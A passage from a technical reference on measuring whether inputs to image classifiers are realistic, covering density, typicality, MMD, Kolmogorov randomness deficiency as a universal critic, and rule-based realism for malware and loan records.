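Theis uses a coin to show how this critic fails. Suppose a program simulates 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, because heads is the more probable result of every toss. This sequence is about 330 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 510 heads, but its probability is only about 10^−292, and anyone who saw it would suspect a bug. The program will almost certainly produce a sequence with roughly 510 heads, because about 10^299 sequences have exactly 510.

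A test that counts heads would catch this bug but miss a program that strictly alternates between heads and tails. We could add a test that rejects alternating sequences, since a working program would produce one with a probability of only about 2^−1,000. But every other sequence is about as improbable, so we could justify a test that rejects it in the same way. If we applied all such tests, we would reject every sequence.

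### Density and the choice of units

For continuous data, the critic has to use density, which is probability per unit of volume and so depends on the units. Theis gives the example of an exponential distribution, which can describe waiting times:

p(x) = e^−x for x ≥ 0.

The density is 1 at x = 0 and about 0.007 at x = 5, so a wait close to zero seems far more realistic than a wait of 5. Now record the same wait as y = e^−x, which lies between 0 and 1. The density of y is

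p(y) = p(x) / |dy/dx| = e^−x / e^−x = 1.

All waits now have the same density, although nothing about them has changed.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, generalise this argument. They propose that whether an input is an anomaly should not depend on how somebody records it, provided that the original can be recovered. If f converts one recording into another, the density changes by

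p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches the volume around x. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it. Under mild conditions, they prove that some continuous, reversible f produces any desired positive density s(x), as long as s stays above a fixed positive number. Their construction changes only one coordinate, which it stretches by p(x)/s(x) at each point. Dividing p(x) by that factor leaves s(x).

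Holding the overall distribution fixed does not solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh convert a small region containing an ordinary point and an outlier so that its density is uniform. They can then rotate the region to swap the two points without changing the overall distribution. Even a perfect density model therefore can't identify the anomalies unless somebody also justifies the choice of coordinates.

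An image's probability density depends on how its file format encodes brightness. Suppose that one format stores the light intensity b, between 0 and 1, and another stores √b. Converting from the first to the second multiplies the density by 2√b for each value, which is 0.2 at b = 0.01 and 1.8 at b = 0.81. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the conversion raises the density of a uniform image at b = 0.81 by a factor of 9^3,072 ≈ 10^2,931 relative to one at b = 0.01.

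One reply is that digital images have probabilities, not densities, and renaming an image does not change its probability. Le Lan and Dinh accept this but point out that someone chose how to divide the possible inputs into discrete values. In their example, about one pixel in 1,000 is white and nearly all the others are shades of black. The white pixels stand out, but the black ones occupy 1,000 times as much of the colour space, so both have the same density. A density test therefore misses the white pixels and flags only a rare dark grey that a viewer would hardly notice.

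A defender of density could also reject the principle and argue that pixel values are the right coordinates for images. This position is coherent, but it relies on knowledge about images that the density does not contain. Le Lan and Dinh ask only that users of density state such assumptions.

### Higher likelihoods for unfamiliar images

The problem also appears in practice. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a generative model that computes an exact density for any image, and tested it on images from another dataset. They measured likelihood in bits per value, where a *lower* number means a higher likelihood:

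| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

The gap for CIFAR-10 is about 3,300 bits per image, so a typical house number had a likelihood about 10^994 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same ordering, and averaging five copies of Glow did not correct it. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per value. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

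Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the data. The two datasets have similar average images, but the pixel values of house numbers vary less. If the log density curves downwards around the shared average, a dataset that stays closer to that average gets a higher likelihood. They derived this from a rough quadratic approximation for a simplified Glow, where it held for every setting of the model's parameters. As the explanation predicts, moving all pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood.

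Other researchers blame poor density estimates. If the true distribution of CIFAR-10 never produced house numbers, a perfect model would give them a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the images would make that density nonzero, as with the camera noise discussed earlier.

Later models have the same weakness. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched diffusion models for images with a higher likelihood than ordinary samples. They found blank images, cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. On a set of face photographs, likelihood was 97% correlated with the amount of information in the image, and simpler images were generally more likely.

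Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, still treats the problem as current for flow-based models such as Glow. Kim's remedy adds more noise to inputs that are less similar to a stored set of training images. It works even when the model receives only noise instead of the image, which suggests that the comparison with stored images provides much of the useful information. According to *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), earlier remedies also base their decision on one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood. The reversal seems to be less common in tabular data, judging by the title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026).

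### Typicality

The all-heads sequence is suspicious because its probability is unusually *high*. Typicality therefore rejects inputs whose probability is far from the usual value in either direction. For an input x made of N tosses or N pixel values, the typical set contains every x with

| −(1/N) log₂ P(x) − H | ≤ δ,

where H is the entropy, the average of −log₂ P(x) per toss or value, and δ is a small tolerance.

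Typicality correctly excludes a sequence of 1,000 heads from the 51% coin. The coin's entropy is 0.9997 bits per toss, but the sequence's negative log probability is only 0.971 bits per toss, which is about 31 standard deviations lower for sequences of this length. Typicality also correctly excludes the plain grey image when Gaussian noise is added to mid-grey. The plain image has the highest density, but samples in 3,072 dimensions almost always lie about σ√3,072 ≈ 55σ from it, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

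A typical input can be implausible, even though plausible samples are almost always typical. With a fair coin, every sequence of N tosses has probability 2^−N, so −(1/N) log₂ P(x) always equals the entropy, 1, and the typical set contains every sequence, including all heads. Even with the 51% coin, 510 heads followed by 490 tails is typical. For the Gaussian noise, a uniform image that is lighter than mid-grey by σ in every value lies at exactly the right distance from mid-grey, although it looks nothing like noise.

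Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues turned typicality into a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). They averaged −log p over a batch of images, compared it with the average over the training data, and used held-out images to set how large a difference the test allowed. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, and wrongly flagged about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, the test could not separate them from CIFAR-10 images because the likelihoods of the two datasets overlapped almost perfectly.

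### What OOD scores measure

Probability and typicality describe how x would rank if it came from P, but the open question is whether it did. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* writes the odds that x is OOD as proportional to

p(x | OOD) / p(x).

The density p(x) is only the denominator of the likelihood ratio between OOD and ordinary data, so it leaves out where OOD inputs are likely to fall. For example, if ordinary data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1, the true density of the ordinary data gives −2 and 2 the same score, although −2 almost certainly came from the ordinary data. Researchers usually judge such scores by the AUROC, which *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes as the probability that a score ranks an OOD input above an in-distribution one. The true density achieves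 0.855. A model that wrongly places the mean of the ordinary data far below zero achieves 0.921, the best possible, because it gives larger numbers higher OOD scores. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for the features of an ImageNet network, where making the density model worse improved detection.

Many detectors rely on a model's confidence, or on how far an input's features lie from those of familiar data, rather than estimating p(x). The 2025 paper tested both kinds. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had learned little that separates dogs from cats, so feature distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Across 14 ImageNet networks, confidence thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

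A detector can turn any score into a test by ranking an input's score among those of held-out in-distribution images. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) notes that this limits the rate of false alarms. The ranking does not limit how many OOD inputs the detector misses, because their scores may be similar to those of in-distribution images.

### Distances between distributions

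To use the ratio, we need an alternative distribution Q for the unrealistic inputs. If an input is equally likely to come from P or Q, the optimal discriminator estimates the probability that it came from P as

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

A change of units divides p and q by the same factor, so D stays the same. The total variation distance measures how well an observer who knows both distributions can do:

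D_TV = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx, and the success rate is ½ + ½ D_TV.

This measure solves the problem of the fair coin when Q is known in advance. Let P be ten fair tosses and let Q always produce ten heads. The observer answers "Q" on seeing ten heads and "P" otherwise, and is right 99.95% of the time. But someone who chooses Q after seeing a sequence x can choose a Q that always produces x, and could therefore argue that any sequence came from Q rather than P.

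A distance between P and Q also does not determine whether a particular input is realistic. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of ordinary photographs wrong and an attacker submits only those. Every submission is a genuine photograph, but D_TV is 0.95 because Q contains only misclassified photographs, and the ideal observer succeeds 97.5% of the time by detecting the attacker's selection. Conversely, when Q is the earlier distribution in which static replaces one image in a million, D_TV is about 10^−6 and the observer does little better than guessing, although the static is plainly unrealistic.

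In practice, nobody knows p and q exactly. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs only samples. It turns each input into a list of features Φ and compares the averages:

MMD² = ‖ (1/M) Σ Φ(xₘ) − (1/N) Σ Φ(x̃ₙ) ‖²,

where the xₘ are M inputs under test and the x̃ₙ are N samples of P. Nalisnick and colleagues compared MMD with their typicality test, using models trained on FashionMNIST. The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that each test flagged, with false alarms on 1% to 6% of familiar batches:

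| Model and unfamiliar images | Test | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, handwritten digits | Typicality | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, handwritten digits | MMD | 17% | 63% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, letters (NotMNIST) | Typicality | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| PixelCNN, letters (NotMNIST) | MMD | 36% | 100% | 100% |

MMD could detect a difference that the likelihoods did not show, but it needed a batch of examples. Theis warns that MMD's power can drop quickly as the number of dimensions grows, so it may need very many examples for large images.

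The Fréchet Inception Distance, mentioned earlier in connection with ImageNet-A, compares the means μ and covariances Σ of features from a trained network:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

The Fréchet distance is widely used to evaluate image generators. For a single image with features φ(x), the covariance Σ₂ is zero and the distance reduces to ‖φ(x) − μ₁‖² plus a constant, where μ₁ is the mean feature vector of the real images, so an image with average features scores best. MMD on a single image has the same problem. If Φ is the list of pixel values, the most "realistic" image is the average of all photographs, a grey blur. Comparing small patches provides a larger sample from one image, but Theis points out that a realistic image need not have the statistics of the whole dataset. A photograph of a clear sky, for instance, has different statistics.

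### Optimising against a fixed critic

A designer could train a network to approximate the optimal discriminator and use it to score single inputs. The network would learn to distinguish P from the Q represented in its training data. An attacker who can query or copy the network can create inputs from a different Q by subtracting λ · U(x) from the loss being maximised, as in the attacks on detectors described earlier.

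The two Gaussians show what can go wrong. With ordinary data around 0 and earlier attacks around 2, the log ratio of the densities is

U(x) = log q(x) − log p(x) = 2x − 2.

No critic can do better than this one against those attacks. But it gives x = 0 a score of −2 and x = −10 a score of −22, so it rates −10 as far more realistic. P produces a value that low only about once in 10^23 draws. An attacker can keep lowering the score by decreasing x further.

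Retraining the critic on the new attacks closes this gap but may open another. Theis notes that this dependence on Q also causes the well-known instability of adversarial training for image generators. A critic used for detection has to recognise a limited set of flaws, while one that must withstand optimisation has to reject every unrealistic input the optimiser might reach. Theis adds that weaknesses often appear only when someone optimises against the critic. In an experiment described earlier, a change of one brightness step got nearly all unfamiliar images past the best standard CIFAR-10 detector.

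Using a perfect density model as the critic would not solve this. Increasing λ would push the attacked image towards higher density, where Karczewski and colleagues found blank, blurry or cartoon-like images.

### A perturbed photograph and a generated image

The assessments below concern two example images of cats that a classifier labels "dog": a photograph perturbed by PGD at 8/255, and a clear picture from a generator that the attacker steered towards an error. These assessments are this reference's own reasoning, not published results.

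| Measure | Perturbed photograph | Generated image |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Probably lower than for the original, but possibly higher than for a clean photograph with more detail | Similar to a photograph if the generator imitates P well, and higher if steering removes detail |
| Typicality | May improve or worsen | Passes if the likelihood is ordinary, whatever the image shows |
| Ideal observer | Very accurate if the attack leaves a pattern that cameras almost never produce, but needs to know Q | Depends on the generator's flaws and on how the attacker selects images |
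| MMD or Fréchet distance | Depends on whether the features respond to faint patterns | May be closer to the average than many real photographs |
| Fixed learned critic | The attacker can add it to the PGD objective | The attacker can add it to the search for an image |

A perturbation can make a simple photograph more typical because such photographs start below the average number of bits. Suppose the average for P is 3.5 bits per value and a photograph of a cat against a plain wall has 2.0. If the perturbation raises this to 3.0, the distance from the average falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and the test rates the attacked photograph as more typical than the original.

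The ideal observer would still be useful for the generated image even if the generator were perfect. The attacker keeps only the images that fool the classifier, and the observer can use that selection as it did with the genuine photographs. A high success rate for the observer would then be evidence of an attack, but it would not show that this picture of a cat is an implausible sample of P.

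## Randomness deficiency as a measure of realism

The ideal observer described earlier needs an alternative distribution Q that isn't tailored to the input. Theis proposes to fix Q in advance by mixing every distribution that a computer program can describe, with more weight on those that have short descriptions. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, which studies the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols.

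### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's mixture

The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because very few such sequences have a pattern that would allow a much shorter program.

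Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, use programs that mark their own end, so that no complete program is the beginning of another. Suppose somebody writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The chance of getting a particular program of length L is 2^−L, and the same tosses can't produce two different complete programs. The chances therefore add up to at most 1, which gives Kraft's inequality:

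Σ 2^−K(x) ≤ 1, where the sum runs over all x.

Ray Solomonoff's mixture, from 1960, leads to nearly the same quantity. List all the distributions Q₁, Q₂, … that a program can compute, and give each a weight πₙ = 2^−(bits needed to describe Qₙ). The mixture is

S(x) = Σ πₙ Qₙ(x).

S(x) is unrelated to S(P), the set of plausible samples. Vitányi and Li cite a theorem that −log S(x) equals K(x) up to a constant independent of x. Logarithms are to base 2, so they are measured in bits.

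The universal critic, which Vitányi and Li call the randomness deficiency of x, is

U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x) ≈ log( S(x) / P(x) ).

The first form compares two code lengths. An efficient code designed for P uses about −log P(x) bits for x, and U is the number of bits that a better description would save. The second form is a likelihood ratio between "some computable process produced x" and "P produced x". In Bayesian terms, if π_P is the prior weight of P in the mixture, the probability that P produced x is

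π_P · 2^−U(x).

Each additional bit of U halves this probability. Because the probability can't exceed 1, U can't fall below −log(1/π_P). An attacker therefore can't lower the score without limit, although this was possible with the critic for two Gaussians.

### One hundred coin tosses

Let P be the distribution over 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The negative log probability of 100 heads under P is 100 × log(1/0.51) ≈ 97 bits. In a language with a compact command for repetition, the program "print heads 100 times" might take 20 bits, so U would be about 77 bits.

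A sequence with 51 heads in no particular order takes about 100 bits to encode under P. Its shortest program has to list the tosses, so K is also about 100 and U is close to zero. A sequence of 51 heads followed by 49 tails has the same probability under P, so typicality accepts both. But the second sequence has a short description, perhaps 30 bits, which gives U ≈ 70.

The critic also does not reject every sequence. A test that singles out one irregular sequence must specify that sequence in full, which takes about 100 bits and cancels the 100 bits of surprise at seeing it. A test for "all heads" or "strictly alternating" takes far fewer bits to describe, so most of the surprise remains when a sequence matches either pattern.

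### The bound on false alarms

The definition of U limits how often genuine samples of P can score highly. Multiply P(x) by 2^U(x) and add over all x:

Σ P(x) · 2^U(x) = Σ P(x) · 2^−K(x) / P(x) = Σ 2^−K(x) ≤ 1.

Let a be the probability under P that U(x) is at least k. These inputs alone contribute at least a · 2^k to the sum, so a · 2^k ≤ 1 and

a ≤ 2^−k.

A threshold of 10 bits therefore rejects fewer than one genuine sample in 1,000. For the 77 bits of the all-heads sequence, the bound is about 7 × 10^−24.

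Any function δ with Σ P(x) · 2^δ(x) ≤ 1 obeys the same bound, and many familiar statistical tests fit this form after a small adjustment. Vitányi and Li show that for every such δ that a program can approximate from below, there is a constant c with U(x) ≥ δ(x) − c for all x. U is therefore at least as sensitive as any of these tests, up to a constant that depends on how hard the test is to describe.

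### Average scores and batches

The false-alarm bound doesn't limit how many unrealistic inputs U misses. For that, Theis relates the average of U under a distribution Q to the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(Q‖P) = the average over Q of log( Q(x) / P(x) ),

which is the average evidence, in bits, that one sample from Q gives an observer who knows both distributions. If Q is computable, then

D(Q‖P) − log(1/π_Q) ≤ average of U over Q ≤ D(Q‖P).

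The upper bound holds because no distribution, including S, gives samples of Q a higher average log probability than Q itself. The lower bound holds because S contains Q with weight π_Q, so S(x) is at least π_Q · Q(x). The gap between the bounds is the length of Q's description, so an observer who doesn't know Q loses at most that many bits compared with one who does.

Theis's example of an easy case is a broken generator that always returns the same blank image. The rule "always blank" is short and the divergence from photographs is large. White noise is also easy to detect because its distribution has a short description, although each sample has high complexity.

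Because of the gap, the lower bound can fail to detect a difference between P and Q. Suppose P is the 51% coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Over 100 tosses, the divergence is only 2.4 bits. If describing Q takes 20 bits, the lower bound is 2.4 − 20 = −17.6 bits, which is no evidence against P.

With a batch of B independent samples, the critic becomes

U(x₁, …, x_B) = log Σ πₙ Qₙ(x₁) ⋯ Qₙ(x_B) − log P(x₁) ⋯ P(x_B).

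Each Qₙ now has to explain the whole batch, but its description counts only once. The average score per sample is at least

D(Q‖P) − (1/B) log(1/π_Q).

Ten batches of 100 tosses give at least 24 − 20 = 4 bits in total, and 100 batches give at least 216 bits. As B grows, the score per sample approaches the divergence.

Some distributions have descriptions so long that a single sample can't reveal them. Theis considers a generator that has memorised its training photographs and returns one at random. Describing this generator requires describing every photograph, and each photograph is genuine, so a single image scores as realistic. A batch reveals the generator when it contains a repeat. At 3.5 bits per value, a CIFAR-10 photograph takes about 10,750 bits to describe, and describing a repeat as a copy of an earlier image saves nearly all of them. With 50,000 memorised images, a batch of about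 260 has an even chance of containing a repeat.

### The idealised observer and what it needs

The definition of U replaces a panel of human raters with an idealised observer who knows P, considers every computable alternative and updates by Bayes's rule. Theis argues that the batched critic resembles human raters more closely than the usual measures do. A fixed score for single images has no memory, so it doesn't change when a generator keeps returning the same picture. A divergence corresponds to an observer who has seen infinitely many samples. The batched critic lies between these extremes, as do people who rate a stream of images.

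Theis doesn't claim that the observer's judgments match human ones. Given enough evidence, U detects anything a person would notice and much that people miss, so a low score is sufficient but not necessary for good perceptual quality. Restricting the mixture to fewer alternatives would give a weaker observer, perhaps closer to a human one, but Theis doesn't specify which alternatives to keep.

Somebody still has to choose P, and the critic can't correct the choice. If P contains only upright buses, an overturned bus may receive a high score even though it is realistic under W.

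The critic also needs a description language. By the invariance theorem, changing the language changes K(x) by at most a constant, which, as *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) notes, doesn't depend on x. The constant can still matter for short inputs. The Python program print("H"*100) has 14 characters, or 112 bits at 8 bits per character, while 100 heads take only 97 bits to encode under P. For 1,000 heads, the program is one character longer but the encoding under P grows to 971 bits, so the choice of language hardly matters. A perverse language could also have a one-bit command that prints a particular picture of static. The picture would then have a very low K and look like a deliberate product, while under other languages it would look like ordinary noise.

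P may take many bits to describe. If P is a generative model with millions of parameters, including the model in a program for one photograph doesn't shorten the program, so K(x) can be far larger than −log P(x). Ordinary photographs then score well below zero, and an attacked photograph might too. Conditional complexity K(x | y), the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input, avoids this problem. With P as y, ordinary photographs again score about zero. The false-alarm bound still holds because Kraft's inequality applies for any y, provided that nobody chooses y after seeing x.

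The most serious obstacle is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. Any lossless compressor gives an upper bound on K(x), and therefore a lower bound on U(x), if its output includes the decompression program or the language has that program built in. If P is correct, good compression can prove that an input is suspicious, but a failure to compress it never proves that it is realistic, because a better compressor might find a pattern that the first one missed.

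### Image compressors as a substitute

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, replaced K(x) with the length of a losslessly compressed image file. Their score is

−log p(x) − L(x),

where p is the density from a generative model and L(x) is the compressed length, both in bits per pixel value. They wanted to explain why models trained on photographs give higher likelihoods to house numbers. In one experiment, they averaged random static over larger and larger blocks until the image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose at each stage. Across 12 datasets, the correlation between compressed length and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihood was mostly measuring simplicity.

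The table gives the AUROC for separating unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 training images, using the FLIF compressor and two generative models:

| Unfamiliar images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
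| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

Theis cites these results as support for U and writes that the problem virtually disappears. This is true for images much simpler than photographs, but for photographs of other objects the corrected PixelCNN++ score is close to chance. Serrà and colleagues point out that CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet share some kinds of object with CIFAR-10, so these datasets are only partly unfamiliar. The Glow figures may also be slightly too high. Ordinary CIFAR-10 test images scored 0.618 when they should have scored 0.5, so the method was partly detecting that the model had not trained on them.

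The choice of compressor sometimes had a large effect. When Glow was trained on pictures of clothing, the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. These models and compressors are now old. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applied a complexity correction to diffusion models and reported results comparable to the best detectors based on generative models.

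The compressor-based score has no lower bound like U's, so an attacker can look for images that PNG encodes badly but the model encodes well, and these will score as more realistic than real photographs. Theis asks whether a differentiable substitute for the compressor could withstand optimisation, but leaves the question open.

Theis finds some encouragement in score distillation sampling, which trains 3D models using an image diffusion model. Its basic form pushes images towards high density and produces blurry scenes. The method works best with very strong classifier-free guidance, which subtracts the model's prediction without a text prompt from its prediction with one. Theis reads this as a ratio between a target distribution and a large mixture of alternatives, much like U. This is only an interpretation of why the method works, and the method still tends to oversaturate images.

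### Algorithmic realism in lossy compression

*The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz, 2025) applies the universal critic to lossy compression, where an encoder sends a short message and a decoder reconstructs an approximation of the original. In earlier theory, reconstructions counted as realistic if their distribution matched that of the originals. To meet this condition at the best possible rate, the encoder and decoder must share many random bits, but nobody had found such bits necessary in practice.

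They replaced the matching condition with critics that score the reconstructions themselves. For every critic that a program can approximate from below, the average score must stay bounded as the number of symbols n in the message grows. The critics test for far more than the frequency of each symbol. For example, in n tosses of a fair coin, the longest run of heads is usually close to log n, which is about 10 for 1,000 tosses. When people invent coin tosses, they make the runs too short, which one of the critics detects.

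Their main theorem assumes that the n symbols are independent draws X from a known, computable distribution on a finite alphabet. A critic may examine a batch of reconstructions, as long as the batch grows more slowly than exponentially in n. The lowest achievable rate, in bits per symbol, at an average distortion of at most Δ is then

R(Δ) = min I(X; Y), where Y has the same distribution as X and the average distortion is at most Δ,

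provided that R(Δ) is below the entropy of X. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits that Y gives about X. A fully deterministic encoder and decoder can achieve this rate, with no shared randomness.

The proof uses a long fixed list of reconstructions drawn at random from the source distribution. Each entry looks realistic because it is a genuine sample. A critic can detect the list only by noticing repeats, as with the generator that memorised photographs. At half a bit per symbol and n = 1,000, the list has 2^500 entries, so repeats become likely only after about 2^250 reconstructions. Hamdi and colleagues also show that when the batch is larger than the number of possible messages of length n, their condition becomes equivalent to matching the distributions, and shared randomness is useful again.

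Using the theorem doesn't require computing K, because the critic appears only in the guarantee, like the adversary with unlimited computing power in cryptographic proofs. A code that satisfies the strongest critic also satisfies weaker ones. But a bounded score can still be large at any particular n, and pixels in photographs are not independent draws. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026) restates the condition for batches and describes it as enforcing essentially every limit theorem that the source obeys.

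### Scoring a perturbed photograph

The following application to adversarial examples is this reference's own reasoning, not a published result. Let x be an ordinary photograph and δ a perturbation, and supply P for free. Write G for the extra bits that x + δ costs under P compared with x, and D for the bits needed to describe δ to someone who already has x. A program can print x + δ by first producing x and then adding δ, so up to a small constant

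U(x + δ) ≥ U(x) + G − D.

The perturbed photograph counts as unrealistic if δ has a description much shorter than G. One candidate description is "a photograph plus the output of PGD on this network", but a program that uses it has to contain the network. ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, or 350 million bits at 32 bits each. The program could retrain the network instead, but then it would need the training images, and 50,000 of those take about 540 million bits.

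A defender already has the network and can supply it for free, together with P. The program then only has to contain the attack, its settings and the target label. Assume that this takes 2,000 bits. For G, take the earlier camera with Gaussian noise of 2 brightness steps, and let the attack change all 3,072 values by the full amount allowed:

| | Change of 8 steps | Change of 1 step |
|---|---|---|
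| G, extra bits under P | 35,500 | 550 |
| D, listing the sign of every change | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| D, attack program with the network free | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| D, attack program including the network | 350 million | 350 million |

At 8 steps, listing the signs raises U by about 32,400 bits, so one image is enough and the network is irrelevant. The image contains much more noise than this camera produces. Real photograph collections include grainy pictures, which would reduce G and make the verdict less clear.

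At 1 step, none of the three descriptions is shorter than 550 bits. Describing the image as "a photograph with slightly more noise than usual" could save up to about 60 bits, minus the bits needed to state this, but only if P specifies the camera's noise exactly. A single image may therefore pass.

A batch of attacked images is easier to detect than a single one because its description includes the attack program only once. If each image needs 10 bits for its target label, the net saving is about 540 bits per image. If the network is given, four images save enough to offset the program's length, and a hundred give a U of about 52,000. If the description has to include the network, offsetting the network's length takes about 650,000 images.

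An attacker can resist this by choosing at random among many successful perturbations, because the description must then specify the choice. About 550 bits of genuine randomness per image would cancel the saving at 1 step. Using a different network also protects the attacker, because the defender's network no longer reproduces the perturbation exactly.

A file compressor can't detect this regularity. According to *One Bit Matters* (2018), adversarial images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 were more complex than clean ones by every estimate used, including compressed size. A compressor encodes the perturbation as noise, so L(x) rises with −log p(x), and the difference between them may hardly change. The true K would grow much less if a short program could reproduce the perturbation.

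Sometimes a defender has no good model of P but does have a stream of inputs. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2020) gives methods for checking whether observations come independently from the same unknown distribution. They rank how strange each new observation looks among those seen so far, then bet against the ranks being uniform. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the chance that the bettor's capital ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%. Such a test could detect a switch from ordinary photographs to attacked ones, but it would miss a stream that somebody attacked in the same way from the start. It can also raise an alarm without any attack, since Vovk found overwhelming evidence that a standard collection of handwritten digits is not in random order.

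### Realistic inputs with the wrong label

The critic has much less evidence against a clear image from a perfect generator. Suppose the attacker submits only the 5% of images that the classifier gets wrong, as in the earlier example with genuine photographs. Knowing this rule makes each image 20 times as probable, so it saves log 20 ≈ 4.3 bits per image. That saving is no evidence against a single image, since 5% of genuine samples also satisfy the rule. A hundred such images save about 430 bits, minus the length of the rule, so the critic can detect the selection in a batch.

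The critic could replace the norm bound in an attack. The attacker would then have to solve

maximise J(x′, y) over x′, subject to U(x′) ≤ k.

The limit k keeps x′ realistic, but nothing connects x′ to the label y. The attacker can therefore replace a cat with an ordinary photograph of a dog, which the norm bound was meant to prevent. U is near zero and the classifier correctly outputs "dog", but the formula counts this as an error. The critic can replace the norm bound as a constraint on realism but not on the label, so the true label of x′ has to come from another source.

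## Realism defined by the rules of a domain or the process behind an input

The universal critic requires a reference distribution P and doesn't determine an attacked input's true label. Both problems are easier in fields where people know rules that every real input obeys. For example, a program has to run, and the total on an invoice has to equal the sum of its lines. A machine can check such rules without estimating probabilities. Some rules also determine the label, as when a modified program is still malware because it still steals passwords.

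F denotes the set of inputs that obey all the known rules. If the rules are correct, the environment can't produce anything outside F, so an input outside F is unrealistic. But an input in F isn't necessarily realistic, because F may contain many inputs that never occur.

### Conditions on real objects

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four conditions for attacks on objects that a classifier doesn't receive directly. A malware detector, for example, receives a list of numbers φ(z) that describes a program z, perhaps with a 1 for each permission the program requests. An attacker can calculate a list that fools the detector, but that list may not describe any possible program. This problem mostly doesn't arise with photographs, because the numbers are the pixels and an attacker who uploads files can set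 each one.

Let T(z) be the object after the attacker's changes. The conditions are:

| Condition | Formal version | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | T consists only of changes the attacker can make | The attack software, by construction |
| Preserved function | z and T(z) give the same result on every test in a fixed set | Automated tests |
| Plausibility | T(z) passes every inspection | Usually people |
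| Robustness to preprocessing | A(T(z)) = T(z) for every expected preprocessing step A | Software that runs each step |

Automated checks can only partly verify that a program's function is preserved. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues rely on a finite set of tests. A program may pass them all and still behave differently on an untested input. The preprocessing condition is easy to check automatically, but the equality it requires is stricter than an attacker needs. Compression alters nearly every photograph, attacked or not, and an attack still works if the classifier mislabels the compressed image.

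Plausibility is harder to test automatically. An attacker can try to guarantee it through the design of the attack, for instance by adding only code from genuine apps, but Pierazzi and colleagues describe the tests as typically manual. Earlier researchers had asked experts to judge the results.

Rules also tie features together. A program that calls a new function may have to import the library that contains it, which changes other entries in φ(z). Pierazzi and colleagues call these additional changes side-effect features, η. An attacker who wants the change δ therefore ends up with

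φ(T(z)) = φ(z) + δ + η.

The attacker doesn't choose η to fool the classifier, so it may help the attack or spoil it.

They also prove that an attack with a real object exists only if some change to φ(z) that obeys the rules on features fools the classifier. A defender who rules out all such changes has therefore ruled out attacks with real objects. The usual certificate isn't enough, because it covers only changes of size ε or less, and a change that obeys the rules can be much larger.

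### A loan record

The following example is this reference's own. A lender's classifier reads the amount of a loan, its annual interest rate, its term and the monthly payment. For an amount A, a monthly rate r and n equal payments, the payment has to be

M = A · r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

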